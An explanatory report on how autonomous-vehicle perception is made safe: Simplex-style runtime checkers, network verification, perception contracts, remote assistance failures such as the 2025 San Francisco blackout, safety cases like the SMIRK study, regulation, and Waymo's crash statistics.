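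### A simple program that can overrule a complex one

The computer scientist Lui Sha proposed a design called Simplex, which pairs a high-performing controller that engineers can't verify with a simple backup that they can. In a car, one cycle might run like this:

1. The complex planner proposes an action, such as holding 40 km/h for the next tenth of a second.
2. A checker calculates where the car would be afterwards, and whether the backup could still stop it before the nearest obstacle.
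3. If it could, the car carries out the proposal.
4. If not, the backup takes over and brakes.
5. The planner regains control once the car is comfortably within its limits again.

With the braking figures used earlier, a car at 40 km/h needs about 16 metres to stop, and it travels 1.1 metres in each cycle of a tenth of a second. If the obstacle is 16.5 metres away, the backup must take over immediately, because only 15.4 metres would be left by the next cycle. If the car starts where the backup can stop it in time, and every approved action leads to another such position, it can always stop in time.

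This can make the ride jerky, because the backup brakes even when a small change of plan would have been enough. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, propose an extra step. When a plan breaks a limit, the checker first sends that limit to the planner and requests a new plan. The backup brakes only if the new plan also fails. The guarantee still holds because the second plan has to pass the same test as the first.

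But the checker needs the distance to the nearest obstacle. If it gets that distance from the same detector as the planner, it will approve a plan to drive into a kneeling man the detector has missed. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), a review by the head of a company called STATE16, describes a similar failure in a warehouse. A robot moving at 1.2 metres a second needs 0.95 metres to stop, including a safety margin. Part of the aisle is hidden from its view, so it can confirm only 0.8 metres of clear floor. A low-level controller that treats an out-of-date map as valid will still accept the command to move.

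One proposal is to approve an action only if it is safe for every position the obstacle could plausibly occupy. This works when the perception system is uncertain and the range of positions it reports accurately reflects that uncertainty. It fails when an overconfident detector reports too narrow a range or no obstacle.

Perception Simplex, the design that Bansal and colleagues extend, gives the checker a detector of its own. This detector doesn't use machine learning. It groups nearby lidar points into objects by their geometry, and its developers can prove that it will detect any obstacle at distance *x* whose height *y* satisfies

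*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*

where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm. Suppose *k* is 0.02 and *b* is 0.1 metres. A child one metre tall is then certain to be detected within 45 metres, and the car can stop in that distance from about 74 km/h. A person lying in the road, 30 centimetres high, is certain to be detected only within 10 metres, and a car that must be able to stop for her can go no faster than 30 km/h. The proof therefore comes with a speed limit, and a company that wants to drive faster has to give up the guarantee for low obstacles.

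The guarantee also leaves a lot out. The geometric detector detects objects without identifying them, so it can't predict that a person on the pavement is about to step off. It depends on a working lidar, and in this design the backup can only make a complete stop.

To reduce needless stops, Bansal and colleagues let the checker use one learned output, the position of the lane, so that it can disregard objects beside the road. Safety standards normally prohibit a verified component from using unverified information. Bansal and colleagues argue that this is acceptable if neither the lane detector nor the learned obstacle detector depends on the other's output. But their definition of independence allows both detectors to process the same sensor data. A dirty lens could then make the obstacle detector miss a cyclist and the lane detector misplace the lane, so that the checker disregards her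 as outside it.

### What engineers can prove about a network

Since the checker's guarantee covers only simple facts, engineers also want proofs about the learned network itself. A network verifier takes one image and a limit on how much each pixel may change, and tries to prove that every image within the limit gets the same label.

A toy classifier takes the brightness of two pixels, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and outputs "pedestrian" whenever 3*x*₁ − *x*₂ is positive. Both pixels start at 0.5. If each may vary by 0.1, 3*x*₁ − *x*₂ stays between 0.6 and 1.4, which proves that the label can't change. If each may vary by 0.3, it can drop to −0.2, so the label can change and the proof fails.

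Real networks contain many units that switch on or off depending on their input, and each pattern of switches gives a different sum. With 300 such units, there can be about 10⁹⁰ patterns. Verifiers can rule out many patterns at once, but Bansal and colleagues report that these methods still don't scale to the large networks in modern driving software.

A successful proof would also cover very little. When a pedestrian turns her head, many pixels change by more than a verifier would normally allow, so the proof for one photograph of her may not apply to the next. Engineers can't prove a property for all images of pedestrians either, because nobody can define that set.

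### Stating how much error the controller can take

A perception contract specifies how large a perception error the controller can tolerate. Engineers prove that the vehicle stays safe as long as errors are within that limit, without having to define what a pedestrian looks like.

An aircraft might use a camera to steer itself along a taxiway. A network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline, and the controller keeps that estimate within 2 metres of zero. The wheels leave the paving if the aircraft is more than 5 metres from the centreline, so the contract is that the estimate must never be wrong by more than 3 metres. A network that is always 1 metre out satisfies this contract, but one that is 4 metres out beside a particular junction and nearly perfect elsewhere does not, even though its average error is much smaller.

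The proof covers only the controller. Whether the network keeps to the 3-metre limit on every image it receives still has to be tested, and rare conditions make that difficult. A contract for obstacles also needs a second clause for missed objects, because a limit on position error does not cover a lorry that the system fails to detect. The height rule for the lidar detector is such a clause, and its developers could prove it only because the algorithm is simple geometry.

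### From error rates to the chance of an accident

When a network can't meet its contract every time, engineers can calculate how often its errors will lead to harm. This calculation, called closed-loop analysis, has to follow the vehicle through a whole journey, because each error changes where the vehicle is when the next image arrives.

Suppose the taxiing aircraft takes one reading a second and can be left of centre, central or right of centre. The controller moves it one position to correct any offset that the network reports. The error rates here are invented:

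| True position | Network's reading | Probability | Next position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | Centre | 99% | Centre |
| Centre | Left or right | 1% | Off-centre |
| Off-centre | Correct side | 95% | Centre |
| Off-centre | Centre | 4% | Off-centre |
| Off-centre | Wrong side | 1% | Off the taxiway |

A five-minute journey has 300 readings, so the aircraft drifts off-centre about three times. For every drift that takes it off the taxiway, 95 end with a return to the centre, so it leaves the taxiway on about 3% of journeys. Halving the rate of wrong-side readings would roughly halve this risk, but the same reduction in readings that wrongly report "centre" would hardly change it, although those errors are four times as common.

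The result depends on the accuracy of the input figures. If the 1% for wrong-side readings came from one error in 100 test images, the true rate could plausibly be 4.7%, and at that rate about 13% of journeys would end off the taxiway. The calculation also treats successive errors as independent. If a shadow that makes the network misread the aircraft's position had a 50% chance of causing the same misreading a second later, more than three-quarters of journeys would end off the taxiway. The network would still misread only 1% of images taken from the centre.

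Road traffic is much harder to model than an empty taxiway. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) estimates how often the vehicle as a whole will fail by combining perception errors with the kinds of trips and traffic situations a car meets. It also argues that researchers had studied the link between perception errors and collisions too little. In the model from *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025), most of the risk came from the planner and its safety monitors mishandling hazards that the car had detected correctly. That result depends on the model's assumption that perception seldom fails, so it doesn't apply to a car whose detector works poorly in fog.

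### Rules about sequences of events

Engineers often want to check a machine's behaviour over time against rules such as "after detecting a person ahead, keep below 10 km/h until she has left the road". Temporal logic expresses such rules precisely, using operators like "always", "eventually" and "until", and a monitor can evaluate them while the machine runs. But the monitor needs a signal for whether a person is ahead, which normally requires another detector.

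*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) replaces the detector with example pictures. An existing network, trained on large image collections, turns each picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and similar scenes get similar embeddings. To define "the gripper is not holding the object", an engineer supplies pictures of an empty gripper. The condition holds while the current image's embedding is close enough to that of at least one of these pictures.

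In one example, the rule is that the gripper must always be empty, which the monitor checks by requiring the distance to stay below 0.409. Over four successive images the distance rises from 0.327 to 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, and the monitor raises an alarm at the fourth, where the gripper has grasped the object. The threshold is set by applying conformal prediction to labelled examples, so its reliability depends on new images resembling those examples. In tests on navigation and object-handling tasks, the monitors agreed closely with others that had access to the true state of the scene. But a robot arm at a workbench operates in a far more controlled setting than a car on a street. And if the car's planner uses the same embeddings as the monitor, both will have trouble distinguishing scenes whose embeddings are similar.

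### Changing the controller outside the design domain

Another 2026 project, SAVE, deals with conditions that have already left the operational design domain. Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues (2026) tried it on a simulated ship in *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems*. SAVE divides the ship's surroundings into a small number of situations, such as "many vessels of type A, none of type B, little time to a collision". It keeps a table of how likely each situation is to lead to another or to an accident, and updates the table during the voyage. If the risk exceeds a set limit, the software finds the most dangerous situation, bars the ship from continuing through it (in practice, by an emergency stop), and recalculates.

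The researchers randomly changed the probabilities to simulate unforeseen conditions such as faster vessels. A fixed controller broke the safety requirements in all 20 variants, while the ship met them in 14 when it used SAVE.

The requirements were very weak, though. One required only that the probability of a near-collision within the next 50 situations stay below 95%. Meeting that limit is no evidence that a ship is safe, and the researchers call the results preliminary. The method also relies on the ship detecting other vessels and classifying them correctly, so it can respond to changes in how other vessels behave but not to a vessel the ship has failed to detect.

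### When stopping is the wrong answer

Most road vehicles have simpler options once they detect trouble, and slowing down is often the best. Slowing from 40 to 20 km/h cuts the stopping distance from about 16 metres to just over 5 and gives the detector more images in which to find a pedestrian. The operator can also withdraw the cars from conditions they can't handle. Waymo paused its San Francisco service in November 2026 after several cars got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). The pause protected later passengers, but the stranded cars had already caused traffic jams.

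A full stop is safe only if other road users can avoid the stationary car. Suppose a robotaxi stops in a freeway lane because fog has blinded its cameras. A driver approaching from behind at 110 km/h needs about 113 metres to stop if she reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes firmly. If she can see only 80 metres through the same fog, she will hit the robotaxi at about 77 km/h. A better fallback is to slow gradually and leave the freeway or reach the shoulder, but the car needs some working perception to do that.

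Aircraft have fewer options. If an airliner's runway detector fails during an approach, the aircraft can climb away and try again, but this uses fuel and the fog may still be there. A small drone can hover until its battery runs low. Unless it can reach a preselected landing site, it then has to land using the perception that has just become doubtful.

A car can prepare for sensor failure by planning an emergency manoeuvre while its sensors still work. Several times a second, the planner can store a short path to a safe stop, based on the latest good data. If the sensors fail, the car follows the stored path, which stays valid for a second or two because most of the street won't have changed much.

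After a collision, the safest course may be for the car to stay put until a person has checked the scene. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi moved after hitting a woman because it had recorded her position incorrectly. When a Waymo car hit a student in 2026, it stopped in its lane almost at once, according to the NTSB. The student got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries. A remote assistant called the emergency services before directing the car to the side of the road.

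### Asking a person

Remote staff can resolve many situations that would otherwise leave a car stranded, but they depend on what the car sends them, and they make mistakes. In January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, and sent its remote assistants a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The NTSB found that an assistant in Michigan replied "No", and the Waymo passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody was hurt.

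All seven companies that Senator Markey's office questioned had said their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but the school bus case shows why that is hard to guarantee. A car can reject an instruction to drive into a wall because its sensors detect the wall. It requests help with a school bus because its own perception is uncertain, so it has little basis for rejecting the answer. A more cautious design would let one assistant tell the car to keep waiting but require a second to confirm that it may go. This would roughly double the work for the most important answers, and staff may not have time for it in an emergency.

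### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and left traffic lights dark across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant before proceeding. The company had introduced these checks when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

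Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission a fuller account. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. For the first few hours they had no notable trouble with the dark signals. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above the usual level and answers began to slow. Some cars waited at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

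The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They also made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that met the regulator's definition of being unable to proceed without help. Waymo says some of these had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. In over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Staff or others had to retrieve the car in the rest, up to about 60.

Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for its whole fleet, according to a figure it published two months later. That can be plenty when cars run into difficulties independently, but far too few when one cause affects hundreds of them. Suppose 600 cars are in a blackout and each needs an answer ten minutes after its last one. If 30 assistants are free and each answer takes a minute, they can give 30 answers a minute, while the cars need up to 60. Each car therefore gets an answer only every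 20 minutes and spends half its time waiting.

If the cars sent half as many requests, most of that waiting would disappear without extra staff. As its main remedy, Waymo can now mark an area as having a blackout, so that cars there treat dark signals as expected and send fewer requests. It has also added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about signals. Both measures are sensible, but they address power cuts, and the next overload may come from a flood or an earthquake. A more general solution would be for cars to wait at the kerb before the junction when a reply is likely to be slow, because an unanswered request does less harm there.

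Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the software in Waymo's cars didn't appear to have failed. He called it an "operational management failure", because Waymo couldn't help so many cars at once and should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began. Waymo told a city hearing that it had held off so that passengers could finish their trips. Both aims are reasonable, and the company could have stopped accepting new passengers while existing trips continued.

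The power cut weakened other parts of the fallback too. Waymo had started calling cars back at about 3 pm because its own facilities had lost electricity. Stanford CIS pointed out that some robotaxis blocked others, so staff might have needed to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the remote assistance system handles each car separately. The fleet had trouble again the following summer, when Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in the city over the Fourth of July holiday, according to Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*.

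Waymo told the regulator that it knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved by hand. But the city's emergency management director told the hearing that responders had moved many of the stalled cars, and that her department had called Waymo's hotline 31 times, with one employee on hold for 53 minutes, The Voice of San Francisco reported. Waymo at first claimed that the number of stops was confidential, and released it only after the regulator asked.

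## How is the case for trust written down, and who checks it?

A safety case is a document in which a developer sets out the reasons for thinking a system safe, the evidence for each reason and the assumptions made, so that other people can look for weak points. Before the San Francisco blackout, for example, Waymo assumed that its remote staff could answer every car's query about a dark traffic signal, which had been true while the fleet was small. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) quotes the definition in UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, which describes a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Other industries used safety cases long before carmakers did, often adopting them after a disaster.

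### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case has three kinds of parts, as Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, explain. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is something that establishes facts, such as a test result. An argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. A very small case for a driverless car might look like this:

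- Claim: on dry, lit streets at up to 30 km/h, the car fails to detect fewer than one in 1,000 pedestrians in time to stop.
- Argument: the car needs about 10 metres to stop, so detection at 20 metres is early enough, and the test encounters resemble those on the street.
- Evidence: brake tests, and 3,000 staged encounters in which the detector found the pedestrian by 20 metres every time.

The claim could be false even if all of this evidence is correct. For example, if everyone in the staged encounters was walking, the results are weak evidence about wheelchair users. The mistake would be in the statement that the tests resemble the street, which a plain list of test results would have left out. Real cases divide the main claim into many smaller ones, and engineers often draw the cases as diagrams so that a reader can trace each claim to its evidence.

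### A case in six stages

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) explains how to build the part of the case that covers a learned component. The method, developed at the University of York, has six stages, and engineers return to earlier stages when a later one exposes a problem.

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) followed all six stages and published the result in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency-braking system that exists only in a simulator. Its radar picks out objects that the car would hit within four seconds, and a camera-based detector checks whether the object is a person. A second network, the anomaly detector, rejects objects that look unlike the training images. The system brakes only if both networks accept the object and it passes a few simple plausibility checks.

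In the scoping stage, engineers describe the system, its surroundings and what the learned component must do to keep people safe. SMIRK must brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. It works on single-lane country roads in clear daylight at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The developers also rated its two possible failures. Missing a pedestrian could be fatal, but the driver can still brake. Needless braking can also kill, and the driver can do almost nothing to counteract it. This stage leaves open whether the requirements for the whole vehicle are right. The York method assumes they are and leaves the proof to the vehicle's own safety case.

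Engineers next turn "identify pedestrians" into measurable requirements. SMIRK's detector must find people within 80 metres with 93% accuracy and miss no more than 7% within 50 metres. It only has to recognise upright people, so the case doesn't cover anyone sitting or lying in the road. Borg and colleagues took the 93% from an illustrative example in the York guidance and checked that SMIRK could achieve it. They did not derive it from a tolerable number of deaths, so a detector could meet the requirement without being safe enough.

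The data stage produces three separate datasets. Developers train the model on the first and test it on the second. The third, the verification data, stays hidden from them until the model is ready for release. Engineers must show that the data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. Completeness is the hardest to show. Hawkins and colleagues count 16,856 combinations of sign, time of day, weather and concealment for just 43 road signs. SMIRK's conditions are far simpler, but the only objects it had to distinguish from people in its simulator were basic shapes such as cones and cylinders, so the data do not show whether it would mistake a scarecrow or a deer for a person.

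In the learning stage, the developers train the model and record their main decisions. SMIRK's developers chose the detector's threshold so that false detections occurred in about 0.1% of images, the maximum allowed. On their own test images, the rate was 0.42%, and adding the anomaly detector reduced it to 0.012%. Internal tests like these can reveal a problem, but developers who repeatedly adjust a model to pass them may fit it to the test.

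A separate team therefore verifies the system. Engineers from another company tested SMIRK on simulated people who had not appeared in the earlier data.

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| People missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
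| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% or 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The team concluded that SMIRK met every requirement, but the last row has two limits because the published case is inconsistent. The requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences, while the team checked the result against 3%. SMIRK's result was 2.3%, which meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit.

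The averages also don't show a problem with one of the simulated people. The verification images showed a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. Within 80 metres, the anomaly detector removed 307 false detections but added 2,762 misses. About 92% of the added misses were of the construction worker, probably because his work clothes looked unlike anything in the training images. All of the added misses occurred within 50 metres. If the three people appeared about equally often at that range, as they did overall, the system missed the worker in about 8% of images, above the 7% limit.

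Accepting nine extra misses to avoid one false detection may be reasonable when a driver can brake for a missed pedestrian, but it would be much harder to defend in a car without a driver. A company that reused SMIRK's detector in a robotaxi would therefore have to start again from the scoping stage, even if the detector hadn't changed.

In the deployment stage, engineers install the model in the whole system, test it there, and list the errors they expect so that other parts can compensate. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 basic scenarios with a pedestrian, including those with the construction worker, but it still hit two people who started only 15 and 20 metres away. The 25 scenarios represented 2,430 possible combinations of distance, speed, direction and appearance, and every simulated pedestrian produced the same radar signal. SMIRK's behaviour on a real road remains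 unknown, and its developers warn against ever installing it in a real vehicle.

Engineers also have to monitor whether the assumptions behind the case still hold in use. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a car's pedestrian detector is meant only for daylight, so the car hands control to the driver when the light fades. A driverless car would have to enter a minimal risk condition instead.

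### Known and unknown dangers

A detector can cause an accident even when every part works as designed, for example when fog makes a pedestrian too faint to recognise. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers such hazards, whereas ISO 26262 covers malfunctions. ISO 21448 sorts situations by whether engineers know about them and whether the system handles them safely.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
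|---|---|---|
| Known | A person crosses in daylight, and tests show that the car stops | A person lies in the road, and tests show that the detector often misses her |
| Unknown | Someone wears a costume nobody has tested, and the detector would recognise him | Someone wears a costume nobody has tested, and the detector would miss him |

When engineers know that a situation is unsafe, they change the system or keep the car out of places where the situation is likely, then test again. They look for unknown unsafe situations by driving, running simulations and searching recordings. Each one they find becomes a known situation that they can work on. They stop when they judge the remaining risk small enough.

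That last judgement is difficult because there are so many kinds of rare situation. Engineers can track how often new ones turn up, and a falling rate is encouraging. But Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, warn that a company may not be able to afford to find enough of these situations.

UL 4600 lists topics that a safety case for an autonomous vehicle has to address and calls for independent assessment, but it doesn't set a minimum level of performance for the vehicle. It also introduces safety performance indicators, measurements tied to particular claims in the safety case. A company that claims its car detects pedestrians early in rain might count how often the car first detects someone too late for gentle braking. If the count rises above the expected level, the company has to revise the claim or the car.

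ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends the two ISO standards to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It covers the safety requirements for a learned component, the management of its data, and the checks needed after release. Like the others, it leaves the developer to decide and justify how many pedestrians a detector may miss.

### Releasing a car before the evidence is complete

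A developer has to decide whether to release a car long before it can measure the car's death rate. Koopman and Wagner argue that even after 10 billion simulated miles and 10 million on the road, the developer might reasonably expect the car to be safe but have little confidence in that expectation.

They propose that the developer may release the car anyway if the developer meets four conditions, an approach they call positive trust balance. The developer must have tested the car as far as practicable and followed sound engineering practice. It must also collect evidence from the road and act on it, and have a strong safety culture, meaning staff put safety ahead of convenience and deadlines.

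Suppose the tests leave an 80% chance that a car causes deaths at half the human rate and a 20% chance that it causes them at twice that rate. The expected rate is 0.8 times the human one, so releasing the car looks worthwhile on average, despite the risk that it is much more dangerous than a human driver. If the car were dangerous, it would drive about 46 million miles per death on average, so the developer would have to wait a long time for deaths to reveal the problem. But if there were 1,000 near misses for every death, a pilot fleet would average about 22 near misses in its first million miles if the car were dangerous, and about five if it were safe. Counting near misses could therefore let the developer withdraw a dangerous car much sooner.

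Near misses are most useful when they have the same causes as fatal crashes. They are less useful for pedestrians the car never detects, unless people or different software review a sample of the raw camera recordings.

Koopman and Wagner also rule out releasing a car with a low safety target and relying on later updates to fix it, and they expect developers to respond to near misses rather than wait until several people have died. These are good rules, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company follows them. Safety culture is the hardest of the four conditions to check, and the other three depend on it. Under this approach, bystanders also bear the risk from any remaining uncertainty, which is a good reason to keep the first fleet small.

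Waymo has published its own approach to the decision. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) explains that the company applies twelve criteria before major software updates, moves into new areas and the introduction of new vehicle models. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe them. Several bear on how the car treats people around it:

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
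|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | Whether the car handles other people's dangerous moves as well as a reference driver, such as a model of an attentive, unimpaired human |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles at each level of severity, compared with an adjusted human rate |
| Vulnerable road users | Events involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, gathered from all the criteria |
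| High severity | Coverage of situations likely to cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slowing and stranded cars, compared with target rates |

Favarò and colleagues say that nobody can yet add up every source of risk into a single number, so Waymo combines measurements with judgement. Its internal committees make the decision. The criteria in the table mostly concern the car's driving, which can look good even when its perception is weak.

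The paper, written entirely by Waymo staff, leaves out the targets and argues that industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure. Readers can learn what Waymo examines but not what result would stop a release. The criteria also depend on someone foreseeing the right circumstances. Waymo published its criterion on impeded progress about six months before the blackout and specified that the targets should account for fleet size, but it still had too few remote staff that day.

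### Who judges in December 2026

How much an outside authority checks before release depends on the country and the kind of machine.

| Rules | Who decides before use | What they ask about perception | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal vehicle law | The manufacturer | No specific test for a driverless car; no defect may create an unreasonable risk | In force |
| California permits | Two state agencies | Stated operating conditions, and certification that the car can detect and respond to road situations lawfully | In force |
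| UN regulation on automated driving | National approval authorities | Evidence that the car drives at least as well as a competent human | Adopted in June 2026, not yet in force |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The government | Whether the car can drive safely and legally without a person monitoring it | Passed; main scheme planned for the second half of 2027 |
| European guidance on machine learning in aviation | The aviation regulator, EASA | Data that represent the stated operating conditions, and monitoring of those conditions | Guidance, not binding |
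| US defence directive on autonomous weapons | Senior defence officials | Realistic tests, including against opponents who try to defeat the system | In force since January 2023 |

American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the government doesn't approve a design before sale. If a defect creates an unreasonable risk, the regulator can order a recall. The federal government therefore usually learns of a weakness in perception after the cars are on the road.

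California checks more beforehand. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for testing and deployment, and the Public Utilities Commission regulates passenger services. The DMV must also approve changes to a car's operating domain. Waymo attached one such approval, from November 2025, to a filing with the Commission, and noted that the DMV had also approved a new vehicle model. But the company still certifies that a car can detect road hazards.

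The new UN regulation gives outside assessors a larger role. A manufacturer must present a safety case and a safety management system, and the authority examines both alongside tests of the car. The manufacturer must also report on the car's performance after release. Countries that use this approval system have six months to object to a new regulation, so a regulation adopted in June could not have taken effect by early December. The UN forum adopted a parallel set of rules for countries such as the United States, which would have to write them into national law.

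An older UN regulation, in force since 2021, requires systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways to have a forward detection range of at least 46 metres, but those cars have a driver who must take over when asked. None of the rules in the table specifies how many pedestrians a driverless car may fail to detect.

Under the UK Act, ministers must publish safety principles that aim for automated driving at least as safe as that of careful and competent human drivers. Each authorised car will need a company that takes legal responsibility for how it drives. The government planned to permit pilot passenger services from spring 2026, ahead of the full scheme.

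Aviation guidance has so far concentrated on machines that work with people. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) describes EASA's first usable guidance, which covered machine learning that assists a human. A second edition in 2024 added systems in which a person and a machine work as a team, but it does not cover aircraft that fly without human supervision. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on its first regulatory proposal for artificial intelligence.

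The American defence directive requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. Weapons must be tested again after significant changes, and senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The Phalanx gun and similar supervised defences for ships are exempt from that review. The directive sets no general maximum rate of misidentification, although such an error could direct a weapon at the wrong target.

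### Should anyone believe a safety case?

A developer usually writes its own safety case and therefore chooses the evidence. According to Favarò and colleagues, Waymo proposed in 2021 that American regulation should begin with manufacturers certifying their own cases. Developers can fairly argue that they know their systems best and that nobody else could assemble most of the evidence. The York method also calls for independent verification, with more independence for more critical systems.

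SMIRK shows how this safeguard can fall short. A separate company ran the tests, but it was a partner in the same project, and it approved a result that failed the requirement as first written. An independent reviewer needs the power to question the required limits as well as the results, and to run its own tests. As a further safeguard, the UK Act makes it a crime for a company to give the authorities false safety information or withhold safety information from them.

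People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that supports their view. An RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry found that the people preparing the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe anyway and missed the danger that caused the fire.

Favarò and colleagues acknowledge this tendency, which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson has criticised, and hope that publishing Waymo's method will reduce concern about it. Publishing a method makes it harder to change the rules quietly after a bad result. But their paper contains no results, so readers can't tell from it whether Waymo left any unfavourable ones out of its case. A more direct remedy is to pay someone to argue against the case. Hawkins and colleagues want the people who collect verification data to look for realistic ways to make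 the model fail, and a reviewer could look for weaknesses in the whole case in the same way.

Safety cases also go out of date. Lee and colleagues argue that traditional cases suit systems with fixed designs and well-understood failures, whereas developers often discover what an AI system can do only after training it. They add that a company may depend on a model that its supplier changes without notice. They focus mainly on generative AI, and their worked example is a system that evaluates bids for government contracts. A robotaxi company that trains its own detector has more control over updates, but it would face the same problem if it relied on another company's vision-language model.

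Their remedy resembles DARPA's "continual assurance", in which developers update the case throughout the system's use. Waymo follows a similar principle. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) explains that monitoring after release shows whether a car meets the measures used to approve it. This works if someone has chosen the right measures. For example, developers could not detect a shortage of remote staff early by counting collisions.

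Machines that keep learning in service would make the problem worse, because they could change between one review and the next. The York method and the white paper by Delseny and colleagues both concentrate on systems that finish learning before they enter service, so they offer little help with machines that keep learning.

Outsiders rarely see a complete safety case, because companies worry that it could reveal trade secrets, help attackers or create evidence for lawsuits. Even SMIRK's industrial partners were very reluctant to be named in anything that might suggest liability, although the system would only ever run in a simulator. Borg and colleagues removed most traces of who had contributed what, and report that legal discussions can completely stall such projects.

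Lee and colleagues suggest that government bodies or accredited reviewers should check cases, and that a trusted registry should store the approved versions so that oversight bodies can compare them and trace changes. This would protect trade secrets, but the public would still have to rely on the reviewers. Without releasing their software, companies could also publish their main claims, the limits they set and the results for different groups of people. In SMIRK's case, that information was enough to reveal the inconsistent limit and the missed construction worker.

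## What has operation without a driver shown so far?

Outsiders can't read most of a company's safety case, but they can examine what its cars do on public roads. Waymo has the largest record, with 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo calculates that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance. The cars have also repeatedly driven into closed freeway lanes and past stopped school buses.

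### How Waymo makes the comparison

Waymo counts about 182 injury crashes involving its driverless cars, or 0.67 per million miles. This includes every crash in which something touched the car and anyone inside or outside it was hurt, regardless of who was at fault. Companies have to report these crashes to NHTSA, so other researchers can check the list.

Waymo estimates the human injury crash rate from police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It raises the rate to include the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are never reported to police. It also gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes than quiet ones. The resulting rate is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had about 1,023 injury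 crashes over the distance Waymo's cars drove.

The difference varies a lot with the type of crash:

| Injury crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
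| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Rear-end collisions make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. The totals don't show how often a Waymo hit the car in front and how often a driver behind hit the Waymo. Inattentive drivers could explain many of the crashes in which the Waymo was hit, but needless braking by the Waymo could also contribute.

The difference also varies by city, from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. San Francisco accounted for 30% of the miles but more than half of the expected human crashes, because the human crash rate there is 6.71 per million miles, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix. The overall figure of 82% therefore depends heavily on Waymo's estimate of the human rate in San Francisco.

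### Objections and replies

Waymo did that analysis itself, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded American research body, has since done its own. It compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same four areas, and found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin, however, Waymo's rate was higher than the human rate, while Waymo's own figures for the city show 84% fewer injury crashes. Both results can be right, because a police-reportable crash need not injure anyone and the institute's data end before Waymo did most of its driving.

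Another objection is that the correction for unreported crashes raises the human rate by almost half. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction when it compares crashes in which an airbag went off, and the reduction there is again 82%.

The reduction in airbag crashes also helps answer the objection that a robotaxi often has nobody on board to injure. Waymo's airbags deploy even when the car is empty, so empty cars can't explain that reduction.

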